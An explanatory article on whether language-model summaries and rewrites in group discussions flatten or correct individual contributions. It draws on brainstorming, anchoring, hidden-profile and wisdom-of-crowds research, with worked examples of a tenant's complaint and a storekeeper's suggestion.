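# Does AI synthesis flatten or correct what people contribute to a group discussion?

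## How language models enter group discussions

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Groups now use these models in discussions to edit a member's suggestion, add ideas, summarize the discussion's progress, or draft a shared conclusion. A synthesis is a text in which a language model rewords, groups or combines what several people contributed. It may correct a contribution by making it clearer while keeping its author's point, or flatten it by removing the stance, reason or fact that made it distinct. Which of these happens depends a good deal on the group's goal, when the model was introduced, and how well the group would have done without it.

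Group deliberation is discussion in which people, such as jurors, give each other reasons before they decide something. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, distinguish it from counting preferences because participants reflect and justify their views to one another, and some change their minds. In brainstorming, participants try to produce many ideas and put off judging them, as when students list ways to improve their university. In collective sensemaking, people pool partial observations to work out what is going on, as when neighbours compare notes on why their street floods after some storms and not others. Agreement therefore means different things in the three settings. It may show that a jury has done its job, but a brainstorm has failed if everyone arrives at the same idea.

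### Four places where a model can act

A model can reword a single contribution before the rest of the group reads it. Enríquez and colleagues count this among the benefits of AI because it helps people state positions they struggle to express. Suppose a resident types "parking bad, old people cant". A model might return "Older residents cannot find parking near the clinic", which reads much better but adds a clinic the resident never mentioned.

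A model can also contribute ideas itself. In *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025) gave student groups an online ideas board and, in half of the conditions, an "AI peer" running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some groups saw ideas as soon as they were posted, and there the AI peer added one idea for every three from the students. Other groups worked in rounds, and the AI peer added two ideas per round. The board marked its ideas as AI-generated. Across 96 students, the AI's ideas were more original than the students', but students who saw them produced fewer and less original ideas than those who didn't. Each of the four conditions was run in a different classroom, so differences between classrooms may partly explain the gap between students.

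A third use is recapping a live discussion, which matters because the recap can still influence the people talking. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) includes an example of such a request, although the discussants in that study are language models. One prompt tells the model to write a record of the discussion, within a word limit, for someone who must decide later and cannot see the transcript, and to state each piece of evidence only once. This last instruction keeps repeated points from crowding out a fact that only one participant mentioned, but it also hides how many people raised each point unless the notes are tagged with the speakers' names.

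Finally, a model can write the summary or joint statement that closes the discussion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) contains a prompt for a "single, coherent consensus view". The model first labels each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, and counts the labels. If more than half of all the opinions agree, the verdict is "agree". The model then writes continuous prose that combines this verdict with the arguments from all valid opinions. If five of nine participants agree, the other four may recognise their arguments in the text, but it still concludes "agree" despite their disagreement or doubts. Enríquez and colleagues defend AI synthesis partly by saying that it need not make judgments on anyone's behalf. A prompt that requires a majority verdict is hard to reconcile with that defence, even if the group would have chosen that rule.

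### How groups go wrong without a model

These uses of AI should be compared with how human groups actually perform, not with an ideal discussion in which everyone speaks and everyone listens. Human groups have well-documented faults, and brainstorming research has measured some of them carefully. The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, claimed that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists tested this with "nominal groups", in which several people work separately and the researcher pools their ideas and removes duplicates. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. In 18 of them, the nominal groups produced more ideas than people who sat together, and the four exceptions all used groups of two.

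Diehl and Stroebe then looked for the cause. One possibility was free riding, where people let others do the work when nobody tracks who did what. In their first experiment, they told some participants that they would assess each person's output and told others that they would assess only the pooled result. Individual assessment raised output, but a larger gap remained between real and nominal groups. Under individual assessment, real groups of four averaged about 32 ideas, compared with 84 for nominal groups.

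Fear of judgment was another possible explanation. People working alone produced far fewer ideas when they believed that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror or that fellow students would later watch them on video. When asked how to improve life in the suburbs, they averaged about 63 ideas without either threat, 31 with judges and 37 with peers. But when Diehl and Stroebe introduced the same threat into both group and individual sessions, most of the difference between the two kinds of session remained.

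The remaining explanation was production blocking, which means that only one person can talk at a time. To isolate it, the experimenters put people in separate rooms with microphones and a panel of lights showing who was speaking. Sets of four who had to wait until the lights were off produced about 38 ideas if they could hear one another and 46 if they could not. Real groups around a table produced 56. Sets who saw the same lights but were allowed to ignore them produced 103, almost as many as the 106 from people working alone. There were only three sets of four in each condition, but the gap is hard to attribute to chance. A shortage of time alone does not explain it, since the real groups talked for only 73% of the session. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later tested a more specific explanation, that the delay between having an idea and voicing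 it disrupts the thinking that would have produced the next one. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this work, identifies blocking as the major cause of the loss.

Fixation is a subtler fault because it narrows the range of people's ideas without necessarily reducing the number. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993), people imagined and sketched new members of a category. Those who had first seen three examples were more likely to include features of the examples in their own designs. *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes a similar finding by Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith from a chat-based brainstorm. A confederate of the experimenters sent each participant between one and twenty typical ideas for improving a university. Participants who saw more of these ideas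 explored fewer categories in more depth, and their own ideas were less novel, although the total number hardly changed. Those who took a five-minute break to do an unrelated task produced 86% more ideas in the second half, across 57% more categories.

People also speak very unequal amounts in group discussions. In discussions among ten or more, four or five members typically do most of the talking. For *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000) had 150 students discuss a plagiarism case in groups of five or ten. Each student ranked 13 issues before the discussion by their importance to the case, and again afterwards by their importance in what the group had said and agreed. In groups of five, members' later rankings resembled those of the people they had exchanged most turns with. In groups of ten, the rankings moved toward those of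 whoever had talked most. A participant's account of what the group agreed can therefore be slanted before a language model summarizes it.

How evenly people talk depends on more than the size of the group. Rose and Diamond (2026), in *"Distributed Voice" During Deliberations*, studied the deliberations of fifty real civil juries and found that jurors shared the talking more evenly when their views of the plaintiff were more varied. The foreperson's conduct predicted little about how evenly they talked.

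These faults are the baseline for judging AI, but the comparison can mislead. A group that moves from a meeting to an AI platform usually also starts typing in parallel, often anonymously. Even without a language model, parallel typing removes most production blocking, and anonymity should ease the fear of judgment. An experiment that compares AI-assisted typing with ordinary talk will therefore overstate the model's benefit, because some of the gains come from the switch to typing.

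### Anchoring, persuasion and conformity

Anchoring, which is closely related to fixation, is the pull of an early value, wording or set of categories on later judgments. The classic demonstration comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, then asked each participant whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Each participant then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it gave 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. Paying people for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

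Tversky and Kahneman argued that anchoring occurs because people start from the value in front of them, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group the same product in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. Students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there, and both groups fell far short of the true answer, 40,320. However, a few later experiments found no anchoring when the anchor came from an obviously random method, such as a die roll.

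The wheel is useful because it separates anchoring from persuasion and conformity. It gives no grounds for a view, so it can't persuade anyone. Its number is also nobody's opinion, so people can't be going along with others to keep the peace or because they take agreement as evidence. In a real meeting, the three effects are much harder to tell apart. If a model's first draft says the residents mainly want more parking, and the final text says so too, the draft may have made a good case, each member may have assumed the others had accepted it, or everyone may have started from "parking" and never moved far from it. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to vary the draft while keeping the arguments and the visible opinions of others the same. A number on a wheel is also considerably different from a paragraph of prose, and the fixation experiments are closer evidence for how a written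 draft affects people. Researchers have found a similar pull toward a starting point in language models themselves.

### How a model summarises, and why its prose runs smooth

Someone who wants a summary gives the model the transcript and an instruction, and the model continues that text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, given the transcript, the instruction and the summary so far. It selects one, adds it, and repeats. This procedure has no separate step for checking that each contribution is included, and the model doesn't count contributions unless the user requests a count. Under a word limit, the summary must lose some of them. The model can omit a contribution entirely or fold it into a broader phrase, as when a remark about a dangerous crossing outside the school becomes part of "concerns about transport". The second kind of loss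 is harder to notice because the summary still mentions the subject.

A single omission from a synthesis may be an accident. "Synthesis bias" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, for losses or additions that follow a pattern, so that the synthesis systematically differs from what the group contributed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares 18 models on opinions about public questions and finds that their summaries tend to under-represent minority stances.

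Training may be part of the explanation. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually train it further on human ratings. People compare answers and choose the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. However, raters tend to prefer answers that the base model already found probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct, which puts an unusual but accurate phrase at a disadvantage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that a scoring model that captured human preferences perfectly would still favour the conventional answer, and that collecting more ratings would not change this. The paper also cites a study of summarisation in which this kind of training made a model's summaries more alike, both across repeated attempts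 at one text and across different texts.

The effect varies and is not inevitable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a study in which models trained on preferences kept more variety than others when the researchers counted only high-quality outputs. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that standard fine-tuning on examples also reduces variety, especially in larger models, but that a method using annotations closed roughly 85% of the gap for one model writing stories. These studies measure how much a model's outputs differ from one another, not whether a single summary keeps a lone dissenter's reason. Training that favours typical text makes a summary more likely to omit that reason, but this does not prove that the omission occurs.

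### Measuring how alike ideas are

Researchers need a measure of similarity to tell whether a pool of ideas has become more uniform, and most use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that represents a text. A model computes these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine.

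Researchers usually measure idea diversity as the average distance between all pairs of ideas. Suppose a university receives three suggestions: more buses, a night shuttle, and student control of the canteen menu. If the two transport ideas are 0.2 apart and each is 0.8 from the canteen idea, the average is (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6. If a model rewrites the canteen idea as "better campus services" and this reduces its distance from each of the others to 0.5, the average falls to 0.4. Another method measures how far the ideas are from the average of the whole group. A third, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of different ideas in a pool. Four ideas that form two pairs of duplicates, with nothing in common between the pairs, score 2.

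Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, checked all three measures against five expert judges, who compared the diversity of sets of research proposals written by AI agents. The Vendi score matched the experts' judgment in 87% of comparisons, distance from the group average in 82%, and average pairwise distance in 81%. That is good enough to detect a broad trend, but the two simpler measures are still wrong in roughly one comparison in five or six.

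If a model puts every contribution to a group discussion into the same sentence pattern, the embeddings may move closer together even though no idea has been lost. The score might also barely change when a synthesis reverses what someone said. For example, "close the road to cars" and "do not close the road to cars" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings can lie close together.

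## When losing differences harms a group and when it helps

A correction keeps the author's point, so readers can recognise one only if they know what the author meant. Flattening removes what made a contribution distinct, so recognising it also requires knowing what everyone else said, since a detail that forty people mentioned doesn't set anyone apart. A single edit can both correct and flatten, by clarifying one half of a sentence and dropping the other. An edit that only changes the style does neither.

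### One complaint and two rewrites

In an invented example, a tenant writes to a council consultation, "The rent thing is broken for people like me with two half-jobs." A model might turn this into "housing benefit rules do not fit people who combine part-time jobs" or "housing affordability needs improvement". Both are tidier than the original and would fit in a council report.

Both rewrites lose the tenant's style. Style usually matters least, but "people like me" also showed the council that the writer has this problem herself. She thinks something is broken. "Do not fit" keeps that complaint, but "needs improvement" is so mild that even the official who designed the rules could agree with it. The affordability version also omits her reason, which is that the system handles two half-jobs badly, and the fact that people in that position are having trouble with rent. It changes the subject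 from how a rule treats certain people to how much housing costs, so the council could respond by building cheaper flats without solving the tenant's problem. A useful test of a rewrite is whether someone acting on it would do what the original asked for.

The housing benefit version is much better, but it relies on a guess that "the rent thing" means housing benefit. The phrase might instead refer to a letting agent's income check that counts wages from only one employer, in which case the rewrite is clear and specific but wrong. In one respect this is worse than a vague rewrite, because readers can see that "housing affordability needs improvement" is vague and ask for more, but a precise sentence about benefit rules gives them no reason to ask.

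Asking the tenant whether she approves the rewrite gives the best evidence of whether the model guessed right about "the rent thing", since only she knows what she meant. Her answer is weaker evidence about flattening. Unless she has read the other contributions, she can't tell that hers was the only one to mention two part-time jobs. She may also approve a weaker sentence because it sounds official, because she is in a hurry, or because she has anchored on the model's wording and now judges her own complaint by it. If she refuses, that doesn't show the rewrite was inaccurate, since people can reject a faithful rewrite simply because it doesn't sound like them.

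The case is harder when the model writes something a tenant didn't mean and she decides she prefers it. She is entitled to change her mind, and the sentence is now her view. But the idea came from the model, and if it gives fifty tenants the same idea, the council will take their approved comments to mean that fifty people reached the same conclusion independently.

### The accuracy argument

One reason to worry about flattening is that it might make groups worse at finding the right answer. The argument needs several premises:

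1. The group's question has better and worse answers.
2. Members make different mistakes, so pooling their contributions cancels some of them.
3. The group's conclusion draws on what all its members contributed.
4. Synthesis makes the contributions more alike before the group pools them.
5. The contributions don't become accurate enough in the process to make up for the lost cancelling.
6. Therefore, synthesis makes the group's conclusion less accurate.

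The argument is valid, but each premise can be false. For example, some questions have no right answer, and some groups ignore most of what their members say. The fifth premise is the weakest, and some short algebra shows why.

The algebra is the diversity prediction theorem, which Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, credit to a 2007 book by the social scientist Scott Page and a 1995 paper on neural networks. Suppose several people guess a number and the group's answer is the average of their guesses. Then:

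group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. To prove the theorem, we call the truth T, the mean m and any one guess x. That guess's error, x − T, is the sum of (x − m) and (m − T), so its square is (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)². When we average over everyone, the middle term disappears because the distances above and below the mean cancel, leaving the variance plus the group's squared error, (m − T)².

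Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 120 and 140. Their squared errors are 900, 100, 400 and 1,600, which average 750. The guesses have a mean of 105 and a variance of 725, so the group's squared error is 750 − 725 = 25, which matches the mean being 5 away from 100. Now suppose the four people read a summary that gives a single value, and each moves halfway toward it.

| Summary value | Guesses afterwards | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
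|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 70, 90, 120, 140 | 750 | 725 | 25 |
| 120 | 95, 105, 120, 130 | 337.5 | 181.25 | 156.25 |
| 105 | 87.5, 97.5, 112.5, 122.5 | 206.25 | 181.25 | 25 |
| 100 | 85, 95, 110, 120 | 187.5 | 181.25 | 6.25 |

All three summaries remove three quarters of the variance, but one makes the group much less accurate, one makes no difference and one makes it more accurate. With the summary of 120, three of the four people end up closer to the truth than they began and the fourth stays put, yet the group's average moves further from the truth, from 105 to 112.5. Researchers who tested the members one at a time would conclude that the summary had helped.

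A summary can also reduce the group's error when it is less accurate than the group. In this example, any summary between 85 and 105 does so. A summary of 90 is twice as far from the truth as the group's own average, but it errs in the opposite direction, so it pulls the average to 97.5 and lowers the squared error to 6.25. Whether a summary helps depends on where it lies relative to both the truth and the group's existing bias. In practice nobody knows this beforehand, because the truth is what the group is trying to estimate.

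More variety doesn't always mean less error, though people sometimes read the theorem as proof that it does. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the average individual error and the variance depend on the same guesses, so changing one usually changes the other. If the person who guessed 140 had guessed 180, the variance would have risen from 725 to 1,725, but the group's squared error would also have risen, from 25 to 225, because the extra variety would have come entirely from one guess being more wrong. Romaniega criticises Page for blaming the madness of crowds on like-minded people who are all wrong, since a crowd can also be badly wrong while disagreeing widely. But he also quotes a later book in which Page warns against choosing a team for its diversity alone.

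The theorem covers only numbers that a group averages. A council reading comments about rent has no numbers to average, so the theorem can't show whether a written synthesis does harm or good. It does show that a group doesn't necessarily become less accurate when its members' contributions become more alike, or more accurate when each member improves.

### Seeing the others' guesses, or talking to them

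Lorenz and colleagues tested how people's answers change when they see one another's. They ran twelve sessions, each with twelve students in Zurich, and asked factual questions such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. Students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times, and earned money for guesses near the truth. Depending on the question, between rounds they saw no other guesses, the average of all twelve guesses, or every individual guess.

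After students saw other people's guesses, their own guesses became much less varied, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up closer to the edge of the range of guesses, so a span of middle guesses had to include about one more person on each side to contain it. This shift was larger when students saw only the average, the condition closest to reading a synthesis. Students also became more confident, although their groups had become no more accurate.

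The group's error did decline slightly where students saw the average, and the reason matches the worked example. One question asked for the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, which was 198. The plain average of the first guesses was 838, because a few people guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean, which gives such guesses less weight and which Lorenz and colleagues used as the group's answer, was 174. An average inflated in this way is far too high, but it pulls guesses upward, which was the direction most students needed to go.

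Their added confidence is a problem for anyone who takes agreement as a sign of truth. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, for example, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, with one model agent standing in for each person and starting from that person's answer. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the groups in reasoning mode still agreed almost every time, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer. These agents were simulating a discussion rather than summarising one, but the result is still relevant to anyone who asks a model for a consensus.

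The best evidence against the accuracy argument comes from an experiment in which people could talk. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017, final version 2018), Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered eight questions alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, they answered all eight alone again. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses.

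Discussion reduced variety within each group, as the accuracy argument predicts, but it increased variety between groups, which proved valuable. Five revised guesses, each from a different group, were on average more accurate than all the first guesses in the auditorium combined. Having a second try didn't explain the improvement, since the error on undiscussed questions fell by less than 3%, although these were different questions and might have been harder to improve on.

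Talking may have helped where seeing numbers hadn't because people could hear each other's reasons and check them, while the students in Zurich could only see that others had answered differently. Navajas and colleagues compared the groups' answers with those produced by seven simple rules for combining guesses, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and the groups' answers were more accurate than any rule's. In a second experiment, 100 people rated how much various procedures had contributed to their agreement. They gave "We shared arguments and reasoned together" 7.7 out of 10, well above averaging. People aren't always good judges of how they reached a decision, but their ratings are consistent with the first result.

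Other studies suggest that Navajas's result wasn't due to chance, but that it doesn't always hold. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites research by Becker and colleagues in which social influence increased accuracy and reduced polarisation. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends jointly on how the first guesses are distributed and how centralised the influence is.

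A synthesis that everyone reads is about as centralised as influence can be, so the independence between Navajas's groups matters. If one model summarised every table's discussion in the auditorium and showed all the tables the same text, each group might still reason well, but their mistakes would no longer be independent. Groups could avoid this harm by not all reading the same text. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, make a similar point about writing, attributing the loss of idea diversity to giving everyone similar AI suggestions.

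### Facts that only one person holds

A group also loses something when a fact disappears, even if every opinion remains. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, decisions in which the best option becomes clear only when members combine facts that each of them holds alone. The classic experiment is in Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985).

Suppose three residents must choose between a northern and a southern site for a clinic. They all know three points in favour of the north and one in favour of the south. Each also knows one more point for the south that the other two don't know. Each resident therefore knows three points for the north and two for the south, and prefers the north. Together they know four points for the south, so if all the points carry equal weight, the south is the better choice. Stasser and Titus studied this problem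 with groups choosing a candidate for a post. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the better candidate. When the researchers divided the facts favouring that candidate among the members, groups usually chose the other one.

This happens partly because a fact that more people know has more chances to be mentioned. If each resident has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while one that all three know has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. People also tend to bring up facts that support the choice they already favour, which in this case is the north.

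A synthesis can make things worse. If a model is asked for the main points of the transcript, the natural approach is to look for what several people said, which favours facts that everybody already knew. The points for the south that only one person made are the most likely to be dropped or reduced to a phrase such as "various advantages of both sites". But how often a fact comes up depends largely on how many people happened to know it, which has little to do with how much it matters.

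There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on hidden profiles. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, note that incomplete sharing doesn't always hurt a group. If the unshared facts point the same way as the shared ones, the group will choose correctly without them. Experimenters also make sure that the scattered facts are true and relevant. In a real meeting, something only one person mentions may be a rumour, and the others may not have mentioned it because they knew it was wrong.

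Lightle and colleagues also list causes of failure that a synthesis might fix. Members face more information than they can remember, and they more readily recall whatever supports their first preference. A written list of every fact, including those mentioned only once, would help with both. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* tests another possible remedy, based on the idea that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts when they think their task has a demonstrably correct answer. In the study, students discussed a murder mystery, and some of them believed that they had enough evidence to solve it. Hidden profiles are therefore a reason not to choose what a synthesis keeps by how many people said it, but they are not a reason to reject synthesis altogether.

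### Different ways of tackling a problem

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Page made the more ambitious claim that variety can matter more than skill. They argued that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of problem solvers does better than a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to be alike. If this held for people in discussions, a synthesis that kept only the strongest contributions could leave a group worse off than one that kept a random selection.

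The evidence came from a computer simulation and a theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues rebuilt the simulation in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. Searchers look for a high score on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random score from 1 to 100. Each searcher has three numbers, such as 4, 12 and 5. It checks the point 4 steps ahead and moves there if the score is higher, then tries 12 steps, then 5, and repeats until none of the three leads to a higher score. The next searcher starts from there. Over 1,000 runs, random teams of nine reached an average score of 94.8, while teams of the nine best searchers averaged 92.5. The random teams beat them in 97.6% of runs.

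The best searchers lost because they shared most of their numbers, so they got stuck in the same places. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* similarly says that members of a varied group set off in different directions and, even if many of those lead nowhere, are less likely to stop at the same dead end. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls this benefit superadditivity, meaning that tools can achieve more in combination than separately.

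In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Thompson showed that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated and close to trivial once repaired. The theorem assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse, that the best solver working alone sometimes fails, and that somebody can always improve an imperfect solution. It then compares copies of the best solver with a random group so large that it almost certainly includes everyone, so the random group's win is unsurprising. Romaniega changed the assumptions so that one member of the diverse group could make a solution worse in a single situation, and members could get stuck undoing each other's changes. Under those conditions, a less varied group that never made this mistake did better.

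The simulation has held up somewhat better, but only for certain problems. On a ring of purely random scores, a searcher that does well once is unlikely to do well on another ring, so its success is weak evidence of skill. Grim and colleagues made the scores rise and fall more smoothly, as they might in a problem where experience counts. Skill then carried over from one ring to the next, and beyond a certain smoothness, teams of the best searchers did slightly better than random teams. Random teams did better again when searchers could draw on a wider range of numbers. When all the searchers worked at once instead of in turn, mixed teams with three or four experts out of nine did particularly well. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* is more sceptical, concluding that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when.

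The critics disagree about whether maximally diverse teams do better than random ones. Thompson found that they did worse than typical random teams, which suggested that randomness explained the random teams' success. Grim and colleagues found that maximally diverse teams beat random teams every time. The two probably disagree because they measured diversity differently. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which compares numbers position by position, so the searchers (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they have the same three numbers. Grim and colleagues avoided repeating numbers across the team, so that the team as a whole had more moves to try.

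The same distinction applies to comments. Ten residents who make one suggestion in ten different styles resemble searchers with the same numbers in a different order, and a synthesis that standardises their wording does the group very little harm. If an eleventh resident suggests something nobody else has tried, losing that comment narrows what the group can explore. The simulations can't show whether the suggestion was worth exploring, because their searchers always recognise a better solution when they reach one, and people often don't.

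### What people are owed

All of these arguments treat a contribution as a means to a better answer. Another argument is that people who take part in a public discussion are owed a record in which they can recognise their own view, even if leaving it out wouldn't make the decision worse. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified conclusions when they confuse different concepts of diversity, which often have different ethical and practical justifications. A synthesis that gives one line to each of ten positions includes a variety of views, but it misrepresents the group if 90% of its members hold the same one.

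HennyGe Wichers develops the case for fair representation in the Noema essay *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*. Wichers starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict in ways that no amount of listening can resolve. On such questions there may be no true answer for a group's errors to cluster around, in which case the accuracy argument does not apply. Democracy can still manage the conflict by letting the losing side keep its standing to challenge the decision later. Wichers worries that language models "can smooth disagreement into synthesis before it takes a political form". A side that never appears in the record has nothing to appeal against. Asking for a consensus is therefore already a political choice, and the people affected should be able to contest it.

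Suppose the council in the invented consultation would have kept its benefit rules whatever the tenant said. Flattening her comment then makes no difference to the outcome. But if the report says that residents want "improved affordability", she can't cite the report next year as proof that the council knew about people with two part-time jobs. Wichers also quotes the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra, who fears that people will question AI-written statements less if they come to see them as neutral. That would make it even harder for the tenant to challenge the report, since everyone else would think it was fair.

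Wichers overstates the case in one place, by calling the problem "categorical" on the grounds that an AI system must always optimise for something. A system set to seek agreement will tend to play down dissent, but a group can also ask a model to set out where its members disagree and why, and Wichers accepts that use. The essay's opening example supports this point. Before a recent election in Japan, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot to collect more than 6,000 suggestions from voters. The suggestions helped reveal a sizeable minority who doubted the popular promise to cut the consumption tax, and the party chose to represent them. It won 11 seats, although nobody can say how many it owed to the chatbot.

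A more serious objection is that nobody can be owed a sentence in every summary. A readable report on 6,000 suggestions has to leave out nearly all of them, as human officials have always done. Some groups also want a single statement and are entitled to choose one. A trade union that takes a single bargaining position doesn't wrong the members who would have put things differently, provided they had a say in the arrangement. People still have a claim to fair representation, but these points limit it. A summary can merge the tenant's complaint with similar ones, keep the detail about part-time jobs if it was distinctive, and link to her original words. It can also record that some people disagreed without reproducing every version of their view. The tenant's approval matters more here than in the accuracy argument, because recognising herself in the text is a large part of what she is owed.

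## Rewording each person's idea before the group sees it

In the invented council report, officials could link each summary line to the tenant's original words. Group members lack this safeguard if a model rewords every idea before posting it to a shared board and they see only the new version. La Scala, Bartłomiejczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Innovation with Generative AI*, built a brainstorming system called AI-deation that rewords ideas in this way to hide who wrote them.

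### The idea editor in AI-deation

Removing names from a board doesn't always hide who wrote what, because in a team of five, a favourite phrase or a familiar spelling mistake can identify a colleague. In AI-deation, a language model acting as "idea editor" rewords each submitted idea to make its author harder to recognise. The aim is to ease the fear of judgment, which lowered output in Diehl and Stroebe's experiments. A second component, the AI collaborator, adds its own ideas.

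La Scala and colleagues randomly assigned groups to solve complex problems with the AI collaborator or with humans only. They report that the editor strengthened participants' anonymity. The collaborator's contributions were more innovative than the participants', but it did not significantly affect how innovative the participants were.

The innovativeness result is about the collaborator, which only one of the two conditions had, so it doesn't show whether the editor helped or harmed anyone's ideas. The anonymity result does concern the editor, but it can't come from comparing groups with and without a collaborator. It also doesn't show whether the edited ideas kept their intended meaning, since an editor can hide who wrote an idea while changing what it says. To isolate the editor's effect, researchers would need to compare groups that see unnamed ideas in their original wording with groups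 that see unnamed ideas after editing.

Removing names may provide most of the benefit on its own. In La Scala and colleagues' later experiment with an AI peer, several students said the board's anonymity let them make suggestions without fear of looking silly. But feeling safer doesn't guarantee better ideas. *The impact of mixed-anonymity on brainstorming performance* (Wöllner, Schweisfurth and Brem, 2026) reports mixed results for anonymity in field experiments, and fear of evaluation didn't explain them.

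### The case for rewording

Suppose a hospital asks its staff for ideas, and a storekeeper who is still learning English writes, "maybe give night porters key for store, they wait for me sometimes 40 minute." An editor might change this to "Night porters should have a key to the store, because they sometimes wait 40 minutes for access." Colleagues who would have skimmed past the original may take the reworded version seriously. A nervous new employee might benefit in the same way.

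*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that rewording can level such differences. The researchers asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals, then had one of three AI models write another version from each person's material. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. These raters found the AI-assisted versions 9.5 points clearer on a 100-point scale, and their odds of taking the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high. Writers who seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained only 2.6.

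It is harder to say whether readers then judge ideas more on their content. In a follow-up experiment, AI-written paragraphs persuaded readers more than human ones overall, but they had no significant advantage when the AI had barely changed how the writer came across. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the extra persuasion came from distortion. However, the AI changed impressions most when the original writing was weak, so some of the gain may have come from making good arguments easier to understand.

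Rewording can also improve the tone of a discussion. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control in an online chat and had a language model suggest more polite versions of one person's messages. The writer could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. The other person reported a better conversation, and neither side's policy views changed noticeably. Letting the writer choose what to send is a gentler intervention than automatically editing every message.

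Later work has used models to check that rewording preserves a message's main point. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), one model rewrote people's comments on personal disputes to sound more receptive, and a second model checked that each rewrite still blamed the same party about as strongly. Changes in tone or hedging didn't count as changes of verdict. That is reasonable if readers need only the verdict, but a group may also need to know how sure the commenter was and why.

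### What the storekeeper could lose

The edit removed "maybe" from the storekeeper's suggestion about the key. She may have been unsure whether the hospital's drug rules allow porters to hold a key, but the new sentence makes her sound certain. The edit also removed "for me", which showed colleagues that she runs the store and has seen the delays herself.

If only one person hands out supplies at night, correcting her grammar won't keep her anonymous. The editor also has to remove "for me", which shows that she has first-hand knowledge. It might have to remove the 40 minutes too, if nobody else could have timed the wait. Removing details that identify an author can therefore also remove reasons to believe her.

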